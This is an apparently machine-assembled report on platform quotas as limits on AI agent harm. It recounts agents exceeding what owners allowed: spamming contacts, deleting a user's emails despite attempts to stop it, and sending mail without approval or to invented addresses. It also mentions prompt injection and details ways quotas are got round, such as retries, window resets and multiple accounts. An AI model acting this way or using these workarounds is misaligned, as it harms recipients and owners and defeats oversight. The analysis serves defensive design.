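# Platform Action Quotas as Limits on What AI Agents Can Do

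## What platform action quotas count and what they can limit

Platform action quotas are limits that an outside service enforces on how many actions an account may take, how many recipients it may contact or how much money it may spend in a given period. Email providers cap the messages a user may send in a day, and social networks cap posts and follows. Advertising platforms hold a campaign to its budget, and payment firms may decline a card used for too many purchases too quickly. Platforms designed most of these limits for people and ordinary software. The limits now also apply to AI agents, because agents often work through the same accounts as people.

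An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools or accounts, often many in a row without approval for each. Whether a system is independent enough to count as an agent is a matter of degree. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, included only those that can perform "the majority of tasks independently" while still relying on a person for critical decisions. Email is a typical tool. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can send, reply to and forward messages from a user's Gmail account. It asks for approval each time by default, but organisations on Anthropic's business plans can let their members turn off these requests.

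In January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent, access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. He had been using the agent to email himself a news digest every morning. By his account, in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. Google lets a paid account in Workspace, its office suite, send 2,000 messages a day, so the same burst sent through Gmail would have used roughly a quarter of one day's allowance.

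Boyd wanted none of this, which affects what a quota can do. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) separates harm that an agent causes for a benign operator (the person or organisation that runs it) from harm that a malicious operator deploys it to cause. The benign cases include agents misreading a goal, operators granting too much access, and outsiders redirecting an agent by planting instructions in content it reads. A benign operator will usually want to stop the agent as soon as they learn of the problem, while a malicious one will try to keep it running and can plan around any limit whose size is public.

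### Three kinds of limit

A platform ceiling is a quota that the service sets and applies to every account of a given type, such as Google's 2,000-message limit. Some ceilings come in trust tiers, which are levels of quota that an account gains through age, payment, verification or good conduct. For example, Google raises a trial account's limits some time after the customer has paid at least $100.

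With a customer-set cap, the account holder picks the number and the platform enforces it. An advertising budget is a familiar example. Desgats's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* describes another from Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects web traffic. A website's owner writes a rule, such as a maximum number of failed logins, and Cloudflare blocks visitors who exceed it. Someone running an agent can fit the cap to the task, such as a $40 budget for an agent that needs $40 of advertising. But anyone who can set the cap can also raise it, including the agent if the operator has given it full control of the account.

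Crossing a threshold for verification or review may trigger a further step without refusing the action, as when a payment firm asks a cardholder to confirm a purchase or a staff member looks over an account. The trigger may be a pattern of behavior rather than the number of requests. Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites, found that clients whose requests almost never succeed were making nearly half of all attempts. According to Frank (2025), in *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates*, it now counts consecutive failures for each account and domain and automatically pauses those that fail repeatedly. This works because the unwanted requests look different from the wanted ones. An agent that sends well-formed messages to real addresses is much harder to detect this way.

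All of these limits sit outside the agent, unlike the budgets that developers build into it. In *RATION* (2026), a proposal for access control in agents, a language model reads the user's request and extracts any limits on a single tool call or on the total across calls. Such a budget can follow the user's wishes far more closely than Google's ceiling does. But it exists only if the developer includes it, whereas Google's count runs regardless.

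### What the platform counts, and against whom

Google counts messages, recipients and unique recipients separately. If a user sends five messages to the same ten people, the totals are 5, 50 and 10. Which behaviour a quota restrains depends on the unit it counts. An agent that sends 500 emails to the same two people uses up 500 messages but only two unique recipients, so a limit on unique recipients would hardly restrain it. A limit on messages would do little to stop an agent from emailing 500 strangers in a single message.

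Quotas do not count some harmful actions. For example, a limit on sending emails does not count deletions. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

The platform must also decide whose total each action adds to. Common choices are an account, a device, a payment card, a project within a developer's account, or a whole organisation. X combines an account's actions from the web, phones and its API (the interface programs use to send requests), so an agent and its owner share one allowance. Google's count likewise includes messages from aliases, delegates and automatic holiday replies. Microsoft applies a limit on outside recipients to an entire organisation, and the limit rises with the number of email licences the organisation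 has bought. According to Desgats, Cloudflare's rules count requests per internet address.

A quota's effectiveness depends mostly on the price of a second allowance. Let's Encrypt asked its users for no contact details, so it had no reliable way to tell one user from another. It counted certificates per registered domain because, as Frank explains, domains are scarce and cost money. Where new accounts are free, a per-account limit is weak against anyone willing to open several. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* shows that, in network traffic, N senders that each obey the same limit can together send at N times the rate, with N times the burst. A Sybil attack, in which one operator poses as many separate users, exploits this.

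When an account goes over its limit, the platform can refuse the action, delay it or suspend the account. Microsoft delays some mail, and Palisade's *How do Exchange Online sending and receiving limits work* describes how mail above the per-minute limit can go out in later minutes. X refuses the action with an error message that names the limit, and lets the user try again later. Google blocks new messages for up to 24 hours, may suspend the account, and may permanently stop a spammer from sending.

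A person whose request is refused will often give up, but software can keep trying. According to AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon ECS API*, the company's developer tools retry refused requests automatically. Let's Encrypt includes the exact waiting time when it refuses a request. These features are useful for legitimate programs, but they also let an agent treat a refusal as a delay and continue until the platform suspends the account or a person notices the errors.

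### Three counting rules

Suppose a platform allows 100 messages a day. How many an agent can send in a short burst depends on how the platform counts.

The simplest method is a fixed window, which uses a counter that resets to zero at a set time, such as midnight. Under a daily cap of 100 messages, an agent can send 100 at 23:55 and another 100 at 00:05. In general, a daily cap of *q* allows 2*q* actions within minutes across the reset. Apache APISIX's *API Gateway Rate Limiting* describes this flaw as well known, and notes that fixed windows remain in wide use because they are simple and use few resources.

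A rolling window always counts the actions taken in the last 24 hours. If an agent limited to 100 messages a day sends all 100 at 23:55, it can't send another until 23:55 the next evening, so no 24-hour period contains more than 100. However, the platform has to store the time of every action. Cloudflare judged this too demanding and used an estimate instead. Desgats gives the example of a limit of 50 requests a minute, where a client made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of the current one. Three quarters of the previous minute is still inside the rolling window, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit. This assumes that the 42 requests came at a steady pace. If they had all come in the last 45 seconds of that minute, the true count would be 60. The method wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of 400 million real requests, but a client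 that deliberately timed its bursts could exceed the limit more often than that average suggests.

Long windows can also leave honest users waiting. Let's Encrypt once applied its limits over a week-long window, and Frank recalls subscribers who used up their allowance in moments by repeating one request, then waited days for more. Let's Encrypt later switched to a method equivalent to a token bucket.

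A token bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains new ones at a steady rate *f*. Each action uses one token, and when the bucket is full, further tokens are lost. In any interval of length *t*, an account can take at most *b* + *ft* actions, because it can use only the tokens in the bucket at the start, at most *b*, and those that arrive during the interval, at most *ft*. With a capacity of 10 and a refill of 100 a day, or one every 14.4 minutes, an agent can send ten messages at once and at most 110 in a day. For certain read requests, AWS publishes a capacity of 50 and a refill of 20 per second. This allows at most 1,250 requests in a minute and 1,728,050 in a day, so the initial 50 tokens hardly affect the daily total.

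| Rule, each set at 100 a day | Most actions in any 10 minutes | In any 24 hours | In any 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Rolling window | 100 | 100 | 700 |
| Token bucket, capacity 10 | 10 | 110 | 710 |

The fixed window permits twenty times as much as the bucket over ten minutes, but only about an eighth more over a week. The counting rule therefore matters a great deal if someone stops the agent quickly, but very little otherwise.

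Platforms often apply several limits at once, and the binding limit is the one an account reaches first. If a platform allows 30 messages an hour and 100 a day, an agent that sends as fast as it can reaches the hourly limit within the first hour, while one that sends five an hour reaches only the daily limit, after 20 hours.

### A ceiling on harm

These quantities combine into an upper bound on the harm an agent can do through the actions that a quota counts:

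**H ≤ A × q × T × r × h**

Here *A* is the number of accounts the agent controls, *q* is the number of actions each account may take per day, *T* is the detection time in days, *r* is the most people one action reaches, and *h* is the largest harm one action does to one person reached. Detection time runs from the first harmful action until someone stops the agent. It is rounded up to whole days because a rolling daily window lets an agent use the full allowance in the first few minutes. A fixed window adds one more day's worth of actions, and for a token bucket, *b* + *fT* replaces *q* × *T*.

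Suppose an agent has one account with a quota of 100 messages a day, each message goes to 10 people, and each message wastes at most $5 worth of each recipient's time. If the operator stops the agent within three days, the maximum harm is 1 × 100 × 3 × 10 × $5 = $15,000. Under the same quota, the maximum falls to $5,000 if the operator stops it within a day and rises to $150,000 if nobody notices for 30 days. If the messages are convincing frauds that could cost each recipient $500, the three-day maximum becomes $1.5 million.

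A quota on messages fixes only one of the five factors, *q*. A quota on recipients fixes *q* and *r* together. In the first example, allowing 100 recipients a day instead of 100 messages lowers the three-day ceiling from $15,000 to $1,500. A platform can't limit the audience of a public post this way, because nobody knows in advance how many people will see it. *A* depends on how easily the operator can open accounts, and *h* depends on what the messages contain. As long as *q* is above zero, the ceiling keeps rising with *T*.

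Real harm will usually fall well below this bound. In AI Village, a public experiment in which AI models pursue open-ended goals, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that the agents had made up most of the addresses and that only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Assuming one reader per email would have overestimated the number of readers by a factor of about ten. A calculation can also underestimate harm, because the five-hundredth message to the same person may do more damage than the first, and a reader may pass a false claim on to others. The bound holds only if *r* and *h* are large enough to account for these effects.

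A single action can also be enough to cause harm. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* records that Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, disconnected an AI assistant from her email after it sent one message without asking her. The message was innocuous, but if it had contained something confidential, no workable quota would have prevented the disclosure.

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give a related formula in which expected harm is the product of the probability of failure, the value exposed, the agent's authority to act, and the number of further steps before someone catches the failure. They present it as a conceptual model, not a calibrated law. They argue that an organisation can reduce expected harm without making the agent more reliable, by narrowing its authority and adding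 places where someone can observe it. A platform quota narrows authority a little, but it adds observation only when the agent hits the limit and somebody reads the notice.

The known cases suggest that detection time can be long even with an attentive operator. Yue tried repeatedly to stop her agent from a distance and finally had to intervene in person. In a December 2025 episode at AI Village, the software developer Dan Abramov complained about unsolicited emails of appreciation. AI Digest's timeline puts his complaint at 18:10 on Christmas Day. It shows another agent writing to three well-known AI researchers nineteen minutes later, and the project's formal rule came at 18:00 the following day. These operators wanted to know about problems and had recipients willing to report them. If the operator is malicious, the victims and the platform have to notice the problem.

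### Why platforms set quotas

Platforms' published reasons for choosing *q* mostly concern things other than its effects on others. X attributes its limits to strain on its systems and may lower them temporarily when the site is busy, so the quota then follows server load, whatever the posts contain. If platforms instead chose *q* with the people on the receiving end in mind, it might still be a good guide to tolerable harm.

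AWS says it limits requests to keep performance consistent and use fair among customers, but requests within those limits can still do serious harm. In the AWS product that runs customers' applications, requests to create, update and delete a service share an allowance of 50, which refills at five per second. An agent with the right permissions could send 50 deletion requests at once. AWS can handle that load, but the requests might delete everything a small company runs.

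The platform's interests are closer to those of outsiders when the harm is spam or fraud. Microsoft's *New Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* gives misuse of its email service as one reason for the organisation-wide limit, alongside keeping the service available. A provider that lets spam out risks having other providers reject its mail, and payment firms and merchants bear part of the cost of fraud, so they all have good reason to limit these harms. But a polite, individually written email full of false claims, like many of those from AI Village, may harm only its reader.

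Quotas can also bring in revenue. The advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) pointed out that a paid Microsoft service for high-volume email is exempt from the organisation-wide cap, and told customers to expect more limits and more ways to pay to avoid them. Charging for volume makes abuse more expensive, which may reduce harm. But it sorts senders by willingness to pay, and a fraudster with a profitable scheme may be very willing to pay.

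Customers also push against tighter limits. Microsoft had planned to cap external recipients at 2,000 within its existing limit of 10,000 recipients, but dropped the plan in January 2026. Microsoft's *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* gives the reason as "the best customer experience". The strangers who would have received less unwanted mail are not Microsoft's customers in that capacity. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality, and Darapaneni and colleagues argue that it weakens the private incentive for prevention.

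Agents can harm outsiders even when no single account acts excessively. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), which argues against shutting agents out of the web indiscriminately, concedes that the internet might handle heavy agent traffic without breaching any cost or volume restriction, yet move so fast that people can hardly use parts of it. It proposes letting particular spaces exclude agents when their presence conflicts with the space's purpose. Because such a rule governs who may take part, no value of *q* can replace it.

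## Email sending limits

A user with a paid Google Workspace account can send up to 2,000 messages in any rolling 24 hours. Those messages can go to at most 3,000 recipients outside the user's organisation, counting repeats, and at most 2,000 unique external recipients. A single message can go to at most 500 external recipients.

The limit an agent reaches first depends on how it addresses its mail. An agent that writes to strangers one at a time reaches the limits on messages and on unique outside recipients together, after 2,000 emails. If it puts 500 strangers on each message, it reaches the limit of 2,000 unique outside recipients after four messages, with 1,996 messages unused. It could then send two more messages of the same size, but only to people it had already contacted. An agent that keeps writing to the same few people reaches the limit of 3,000 first. With the same two outsiders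 on every message, for example, it has to stop after 1,500 messages.

The limit on recipients per message also depends on how the agent connects. An agent can address 500 people per message through the Gmail API, but only 100 through the older method that desktop mail programs use. Even with the lower limit, it can reach 2,000 strangers with 20 messages, which software can easily send.

The next day the agent can write to 2,000 other people, so one account can reach up to 60,000 different outsiders in 30 days if nobody stops it. If each email wastes at most $5 worth of its reader's time, as in the earlier example, the harm is at most $10,000 on the first day and $300,000 over the month. Hitting the limit does little to lower these figures, because the limits reset once Google's block of up to 24 hours ends. An agent that hits the limit every day sends about as much mail as one that stays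 just below it. To reduce the harm further, Google has to recognise the mail as spam and restrict the account for longer.

Automatically forwarded mail has a separate limit of 10,000 messages a day. If an outsider tricked an agent into setting up a forwarding rule, the account could leak five times as many messages a day as the agent could send directly.

### Earning a full quota

Google gives trial accounts a quarter of the normal allowance, or 500 messages a day and 500 unique outside recipients. The limits rise only after the customer switches to a paid subscription and has paid at least $100 in total, and the increase can take up to 75 days after that. The price of a web domain bought from Google doesn't count towards the $100. Trial users who have used up their email allowance can still share documents with outsiders, but Google stops sending those outsiders email notifications, so users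 can't get around the limit that way.

The $100 is cheap for a spammer, at about a sixth of a cent for each of the 60,000 people a full account can reach in a month. The wait is probably the greater deterrent, since it gives Google more than two months to notice bad mail. But a spammer who emails 500 outsiders a day could still reach 37,500 people in those 75 days.

Trust tiers do much less to limit a well-meaning operator's agent, because trust is based on the account's history, not the agent's. If a firm that has paid Google for years connects an untested agent, the agent immediately gets the full 2,000-message limit.

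### Microsoft's higher ceiling

Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service for organisations, lets one mailbox send to 10,000 recipients in a rolling 24-hour period, with up to 1,000 recipients per message and 30 messages per minute. Microsoft sets no lower per-mailbox limit for recipients outside the organisation. An agent could use up the day's allowance with ten messages in under a minute, and could reach 300,000 outside recipients in 30 days, five times as many as through Google.

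A second limit covers the whole organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) gives the number of external recipients allowed per day as

**500 × N^0.7 + 9,500**

where N is the number of email licences the organisation holds. One licence gives 10,000 recipients, ten give 12,006 and a hundred give 22,059. Without this limit, a hundred mailboxes could together send to a million outsiders a day, so it removes about 98% of what a large group of agents could otherwise do. For a single agent in a small firm it changes nothing, because the agent reaches its own mailbox's limit first. That agent can also get in its colleagues' way. In a ten-person firm it could use five-sixths of the shared allowance, and a second one would soon leave everybody unable to email customers. Microsoft introduced the limit without an alert for administrators, though it planned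 to add one at 80% of the quota.

Microsoft has recently made its limit on external recipients depend on an organisation's age as well. According to Microsoft's *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026), a new organisation gets 10% of the standard quota for its first month, 25% for its second and the full amount after 60 days. Microsoft scheduled the change for September to November 2026. Under the new limits, a new customer with one licence can email about 105,000 external recipients in its first 60 days, down from 600,000. Microsoft also cut the allowance for trial organisations from 5,000 external recipients a day to 500.

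### The limit Microsoft withdrew

In January 2026, Microsoft dropped a planned cap of 2,000 external recipients a day, which would have applied to established customers too. The cap would have cut the number of external recipients each mailbox could email in 30 days from 300,000 to 60,000, the same as Google's limit. When Microsoft announced the cap in April 2024, it said it wanted to reduce "unfair usage and abuse" of the service.

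Microsoft first planned to enforce the cap from January 2025, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026). After more than one postponement, the dates were April 2026 for new and trial organisations and October 2026 for existing ones. Microsoft then cancelled the cap "indefinitely", according to its *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026). Petri's *Exchange Online Cancels External Recipient Limit Following Customer Feedback* reports that customers had told Microsoft the limit caused "significant operational challenges", especially because the available bulk-sending products had limited capabilities.

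Office 365 for IT Pros points out that few mailboxes would have exceeded the limit, but some of them sent mail that businesses depended on. Microsoft's alternative cost extra and was hard for non-technical staff to set up. One reader of the site described an employer that once a year sends renewal notices to about 38,000 companies over five days. That is about 7,600 a day, within the existing limit of 10,000 but nearly four times Microsoft's proposed cap.

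This firm may need very little of its allowance on the other 360 days, but an agent could use all of it on any of them. A limit that applies to every customer has to allow for unusual but legitimate peaks, so it will be far higher than most accounts need on most days.

Organisations can set much lower caps for their own users. Central Piedmont Community College's *Exchange Online Anti-Spam Sending Limits* allows students 25 external recipients an hour and 100 recipients of any kind a day, and a student who exceeds either limit can't send until the next day. The same daily cap on an agent's mailbox would reduce its maximum reach over 30 days from 300,000 people to 3,000, as long as the agent couldn't change the setting.

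### Amazon's sandbox

Companies use Amazon SES, AWS's bulk email service, to send newsletters, receipts and password resets from their own software. All new accounts start in a restricted mode called the sandbox. According to AWS's *Request production access (Moving out of the Amazon SES sandbox)*, a sandboxed account can send 200 messages a day, and only to addresses and domains that the customer has verified. An agent in the sandbox therefore can't email strangers at all, which restricts it far more than a low daily quota alone would. AWS lists accidental sends among the things the sandbox protects against.

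To leave the sandbox, a customer describes the mail it plans to send, gives its website address and confirms that recipients have asked to hear from it. AWS reviews the request and aims to give a first answer within 24 hours. After that there is no standard quota, and the number varies with the customer's use, according to AWS's *Service quotas in Amazon SES*. AWS's *Increasing your Amazon SES sending quotas* says that AWS may raise the quota automatically for customers who send high-quality mail, often before they need the increase. A company with a good record can therefore build up a large unused allowance, and an agent that later goes wrong can use all of it.

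| Account | Most different outsiders in a day | Fewest messages needed | Most different outsiders in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace, paid, full limits | 2,000 | 4 | 60,000 |
| Google Workspace, trial limits | 500 | 1 | 15,000 |
| Exchange Online, one licence, over 60 days old | 10,000 | 10 | 300,000 |
| Exchange Online, one licence, first month | 1,000 | 1 | 30,000 |
| Exchange Online, trial | 500 | 1 | 15,000 |
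| Amazon SES, sandbox | Verified addresses only | – | Verified addresses only |

The monthly figures assume that the account keeps the same limits for 30 days and that nobody notices anything wrong with the mail.

### Limits that respond to complaints

A sending cap applies equally to 2,000 appointment reminders and 2,000 scam emails. Email services also have controls that depend on what happens to mail after it is sent.

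Amazon SES tracks the share of an account's messages that bounce because of a permanent failure, such as a nonexistent address, and the share that recipients report as spam. According to AWS's *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs*, AWS reviews an account at 5% bounces or 0.1% complaints, and may stop it from sending at 10% bounces or 0.5% complaints. An agent that invents addresses, as the ones in AI Village did, would pass the bounce threshold quickly. However, the account can usually keep sending during a review, so reaching the lower thresholds doesn't usually stop the agent.

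Gmail applies its own rules to incoming mail, whichever service sent it. Google's *Email sender guidelines* requires everyone who emails personal Gmail accounts to keep the rate of spam reports below 0.3%. Bulk senders, who send 5,000 or more messages a day, must also pass three technical checks showing that their mail comes from the domain it names, and must let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* adds that the 5,000 is counted across a domain and its subdomains. A domain that reaches this number once remains a bulk sender permanently.

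Suppose two companies each send 5,000 emails to Gmail users in a day. One sends a newsletter that people signed up for, and two recipients report it as spam. The other uses an agent to pitch a product to strangers, and 50 recipients report it. A sending cap would apply equally to both companies. Under Gmail's rules, however, the first has a spam rate of 0.04%, while the second has a rate of 1%, more than three times the 0.3% limit, which it would have reached with 15 complaints.

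However, Google says that inbox delivery already suffers above 0.1%, before a sender reaches the 0.3% limit, and suffers more from 0.3%. A bulk sender above 0.3% also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row. The agent may send as much as before, but fewer people see its messages. In the earlier formula, this lowers the number of people each message reaches and leaves *q* unchanged.

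Complaints also give a well-meaning operator a reason to check what the agent is sending. The agent's bad mail damages the reputation of the whole domain, so the company's invoices may start landing in spam folders too. This incentive is much weaker for a fraudster using a disposable domain.

This protection has several gaps. Google calculates the spam rate once a day, so an agent can send a full day's quota before the rate reflects any of it. A large volume of wanted mail can also hide a few harmful messages. If a company sends 50,000 newsletters that nobody reports and its agent sends 200 fraudulent messages, 40 complaints about the agent come to 0.08% of the total, even though a fifth of the agent's recipients complained. The rules don't cover mail to Workspace accounts, which leaves out many people's work addresses. A single Workspace account can't become a bulk sender on its own, because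 it can send to only 3,000 outsiders a day. Above all, the protection depends on recipients recognising that something is wrong. They will complain about a clumsy sales pitch, but they may not report a convincing fraud until they have lost money.

### What happened to spam

Google's published figures on its rules for senders mostly measure authentication, which is proof that a message comes from the domain it names. The number of unauthenticated messages that Gmail users received fell by 75% after an earlier requirement that all mail to Gmail carry some form of authentication, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Google later credited its bulk-sender rules with a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail sells authentication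 services, so it has an interest in the subject.

Authentication does not show whether a message is harmless or a scam. An agent that works through a properly configured company account sends authenticated mail from the start, so authentication rules do little to restrain it.

*Gmail's latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (9to5Google, 2024) provides a more direct measure. Google reported 35% fewer scams in inboxes during the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. The bulk-sender rules took effect between the two periods, but Google credited new AI filters, including a language model that blocked 20% more spam than before. The comparison can't separate the effects of the rules and the filters. It also doesn't measure the effect of the daily caps on senders, which were in place during both periods.

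### Mailboxes built for agents

Some companies now sell email accounts for AI agents. One of them, Nylas, caps each account on its free plan at 20 messages a day, down from 200 according to an earlier version of its *Agent Account usage limits*. The free plan also allows three accounts and 3,000 messages a month in total. Three accounts sending 200 messages a day would have used up the monthly allowance in five days. At the new cap they can send only 1,800 in 30 days, so they always hit the daily limit before the monthly one. Nylas also closed a loophole that let customers delete and recreate accounts freely. Every account they create now counts towards the month's three.

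In *Designing Send Limits for AI Agents*, first published on Nylas's own site, Muhammad argues for sending limits because an agent can fail in ways that a human sender doesn't. It may resend the same message over and over, reply to automated mail, or follow instructions that an outsider has planted in an email. Muhammad sees the quota as a limit on the damage from all of these failures.

An agent can enter a retry loop when it gets no confirmation that an email went out and so sends it again. With a daily cap of 20 emails, the recipient gets at most 20 copies that day, but software can prevent the duplicates altogether. Nylas lets a program attach an identifying key to each request and doesn't queue a second copy if the program repeats a request with the same key.

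Replies to automated mail can also go on indefinitely. When an email can't be delivered, the sender gets a notice from an automated address, often called "mailer-daemon". An agent that mistakes the notice for a person's reply may answer it, get another automated message and answer that too. The sending cap ends the exchange, usually before anyone has read any of it. A loop aimed at a real person is worse, but the receiving service may limit it. Exchange Online accepts at most 3,600 messages an hour into one mailbox and at most a third of those from any single sender, which still lets one agent send a person about 1,200 emails an hour.

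How well the cap protects against planted instructions depends on what the attacker wants. A limit of 20 messages a day makes the agent hardly worth hijacking to send spam, but an attacker who wants a confidential file needs only one message. Restricting the addresses the agent may write to would do more to prevent that theft than any cap on the number of messages.

Nylas removes the daily cap on paid plans, though customers can set their own. The cheapest paid plan has a firm limit of 10,000 messages a month, but at the permitted rate of five messages a second, an agent could send them all in 33 minutes. On the next plan up, Nylas keeps sending after the first 50,000 messages and charges $0.80 per thousand for the extra ones. At five a second, an agent could send 432,000 messages in a day, and the extra messages would cost around $300. Muhammad advises setting a cap at about twice the agent's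 busiest day in the past week, which would be about 60 emails for an agent that has never sent more than 30 in a day.

Muhammad also argues that agents rarely reach the daily quota because bounces and complaints usually stop them first. That can't be true of free accounts, which are limited to 20 messages a day, but it is plausible on paid plans, where Nylas may pause a whole domain if its bounce or complaint rate stays high. However, Nylas doesn't measure these rates for domains that send very little, and Gmail doesn't pass complaints back to senders. An agent that writes mainly to Gmail users could annoy many of them without raising the complaint rate Nylas measures.

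Other providers' limits also rise steeply with price. AgentMail's *What are the rate limits?* lists 3,000 emails a month on the free plan and 150,000 on a plan for startups. According to *Send limits, and the error codes behind them*, Mails.ai allows free users 300 recipients a day and those who pay $20 a month 5,000, which is more than twice Google's limit on unique external recipients.

Mails.ai also limits free users to 30 recipients an hour. Nylas' *Set policies on an AI agent inbox* recommends adding an hourly cap because an agent can use up a daily quota within minutes. If the operator of a free Mails.ai account stops a misbehaving agent within an hour, the agent will have reached at most 30 people, or 60 if the hourly counter reset during that time. An agent on Google Workspace could have reached 2,000 in the same hour.

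## Posting, following and messaging limits on social platforms

An unverified account on X, formerly Twitter, can publish 50 original posts and 200 replies a day. X also sets daily limits of 500 direct messages and 400 new follows. An account that already follows 5,000 others can follow more only within a ratio that X sets for each account.

Each allowance is separate, so an agent that has run out of posts can still send messages. The table shows the most that one free account could do in 30 days if it started out following nobody.

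| Action | Limit per day | Most in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 50 | 1,500 |
| Replies | 200 | 6,000 |
| Direct messages | 500 | 15,000 |
| Accounts followed at once | 400 new ones | 5,000, then more if X's ratio allows |

Direct messages make up two-thirds of the 22,500 posts, replies and messages. If every message and reply went to a different person, the agent would contact 21,000 people, about a third of the 60,000 that a paid Google account can reach by email. Twitter's message limit was higher in January 2021, at 1,000 a day.

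At 400 follows a day, the agent would reach the 5,000-account threshold on the thirteenth day. But the threshold applies only to the number of accounts it currently follows, so an agent that unfollowed people as it went could keep following 400 new ones a day, or 12,000 in 30 days. X has separate rules against aggressive following, but it has to detect the pattern to enforce them.

X allows four times as many replies as original posts, perhaps because ordinary conversations take many replies. Replies are also more useful to an agent with no followers, whose original posts may go unseen, because they appear under someone else's post, where the author and other readers can see them.

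### The cut from 2,400 posts to 50

Until May 2026, X allowed 2,400 posts a day and 50 per half hour. It changed the English version of its help page on 15 May, according to Roboin Blog's *Can you only post 50 times a day on X?*. The new limit cuts the number of original posts a free account can publish by 98%. If the old limit included replies, the monthly maximum for posts and replies combined fell from 72,000 to 7,500, or by about 90%.

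X still divides the daily allowance into half-hourly limits but doesn't publish the new figures. An even split would allow about one original post every half-hour. Keeping the old half-hourly limit of 50 would let an agent publish the whole day's posts within half an hour.

When one user tested the new limit, a free account stopped working after 50 posts and showed only a general error message that didn't mention the limit. An agent that gets this message can't tell whether it has used up its quota or hit a temporary fault.

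The limit also affects people who post a lot. The news report *X now limits free users to 50 posts a day* (2026) mentions sports fans and pop culture commentators who post throughout a game or a show.

Unverified accounts on X can avoid the limit of 50 original posts a day by paying for Premium or Premium+, which come with a blue checkmark. According to Roboin Blog, "unverified" includes free accounts and those on Basic, the cheapest paid plan. The blog infers that accounts with a checkmark can still post 2,400 times a day, because that number still appears further down X's help page. X may have forgotten to remove it, in which case the limit for these accounts is unknown. If the inference is right, a Premium or Premium+ subscription raises the limit on original posts 48-fold.

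X says it sets limits to reduce strain on its systems, but 2,400 posts from a subscriber cause as much strain as 2,400 from a free account. The exemption for subscribers therefore makes sense mainly as a paid feature, or as a way to make large numbers of spam accounts expensive. Like Google's higher limits for paying customers, it doesn't depend on how safe the subscriber's agent is.

Meta's WhatsApp has gone further in charging for message volume. Dataconomy's *WhatsApp Business gets hit with new messaging limits* (2025) describes a plan to give business accounts 250 free customised broadcast messages a month and charge for any more. Nacinovich's *El nuevo límite que aplicará WhatsApp Business a los mensajes* (2026) reports a later plan for 1,000 free messages a month per number. A free allowance doesn't stop an agent from sending more messages, though an unexpected bill may alert an operator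 who hasn't been watching the agent.

### Counting points or counting people

The social network Bluesky counts different actions toward the same limits. According to Bluesky's *Rate Limits*, an account can use 5,000 points an hour and 35,000 a day. It uses three points to create a record, such as a post, a like or a follow, two to change a record, and one to delete a record.

An agent that only creates records can make 1,666 in an hour and 11,666 in a day. At full speed it would use up the day's points in seven hours. Over 30 days it could create about 350,000 records. If these were all posts, that would be more than 40 times the posts and replies X allows a free account.

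The limit is this high because Bluesky set it above the activity of its most active human users. Bluesky's *Rate Limits, PDS Distribution v3, and More* lists bots that follow every user or like every post as examples of what the company wanted to restrain. Bluesky introduced the limit without notice so that announcing it wouldn't invite abuse. An agent that is only as active as the busiest human user never reaches the limit, however harmful its posts are.

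Bluesky's shared points budget has an advantage over X's separate counters, because every like leaves fewer points for posts. Agents also can't save points by bundling actions. If a program creates ten records in a single request, Bluesky deducts points for all ten.

But the amount of quota an action uses has little to do with the harm it can cause. A like uses as much as a post that spreads a false accusation. Deletion uses the least, although the account's owner may regret it most. An agent with access to an account could delete 5,000 posts in an hour.

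A platform could assign different point values to actions. If a reply to a stranger used 30 points, an agent could send at most 166 such replies an hour and 1,166 a day, but could still post freely to its own followers.

Bluesky's points system applies only to accounts on its own servers, and others can run servers with looser rules. But Bluesky's relay, which passes on activity from those servers, accepts only 10,000 events a day from a new server unless Bluesky agrees to raise the limit. An operator would therefore gain little at first by moving an agent to a new server.

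WhatsApp's service for larger businesses limits how many different people a business can message, instead of how many actions it can take. According to Meta's *Messaging Limits*, this limit applies outside "customer service windows", which open when a customer writes to the business. Alibaba Cloud's *Changes to WhatsApp messaging limits* (2025) lists the levels as 250 people for a new business, then 2,000, 10,000, 100,000 and finally no limit. Since October 2025, all of a business's phone numbers have shared one allowance, so adding numbers doesn't increase it.

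Suppose an agent replies to 1,000 people who have just written to it and also messages 250 strangers. If each message used three points, as creating a record does on Bluesky, the agent would use 3,750 points, four-fifths of them on replies. Meta would count only the messages to the 250 strangers, which would use up a new business's allowance. Meta's method therefore restricts unwanted contact much more closely.

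The limit becomes weaker as a business grows. To qualify for a higher limit, a business must send messages that Meta rates as high quality and have used at least half of its current limit in the past seven days. One way to reach a limit of 2,000 a day is to send 2,000 well-rated messages to different people within 30 days, which takes eight days at 250 a day. At 10,000 a day, an agent could contact 300,000 people in 30 days, as many as from an Exchange Online mailbox.

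### WhatsApp's limit on unanswered messages

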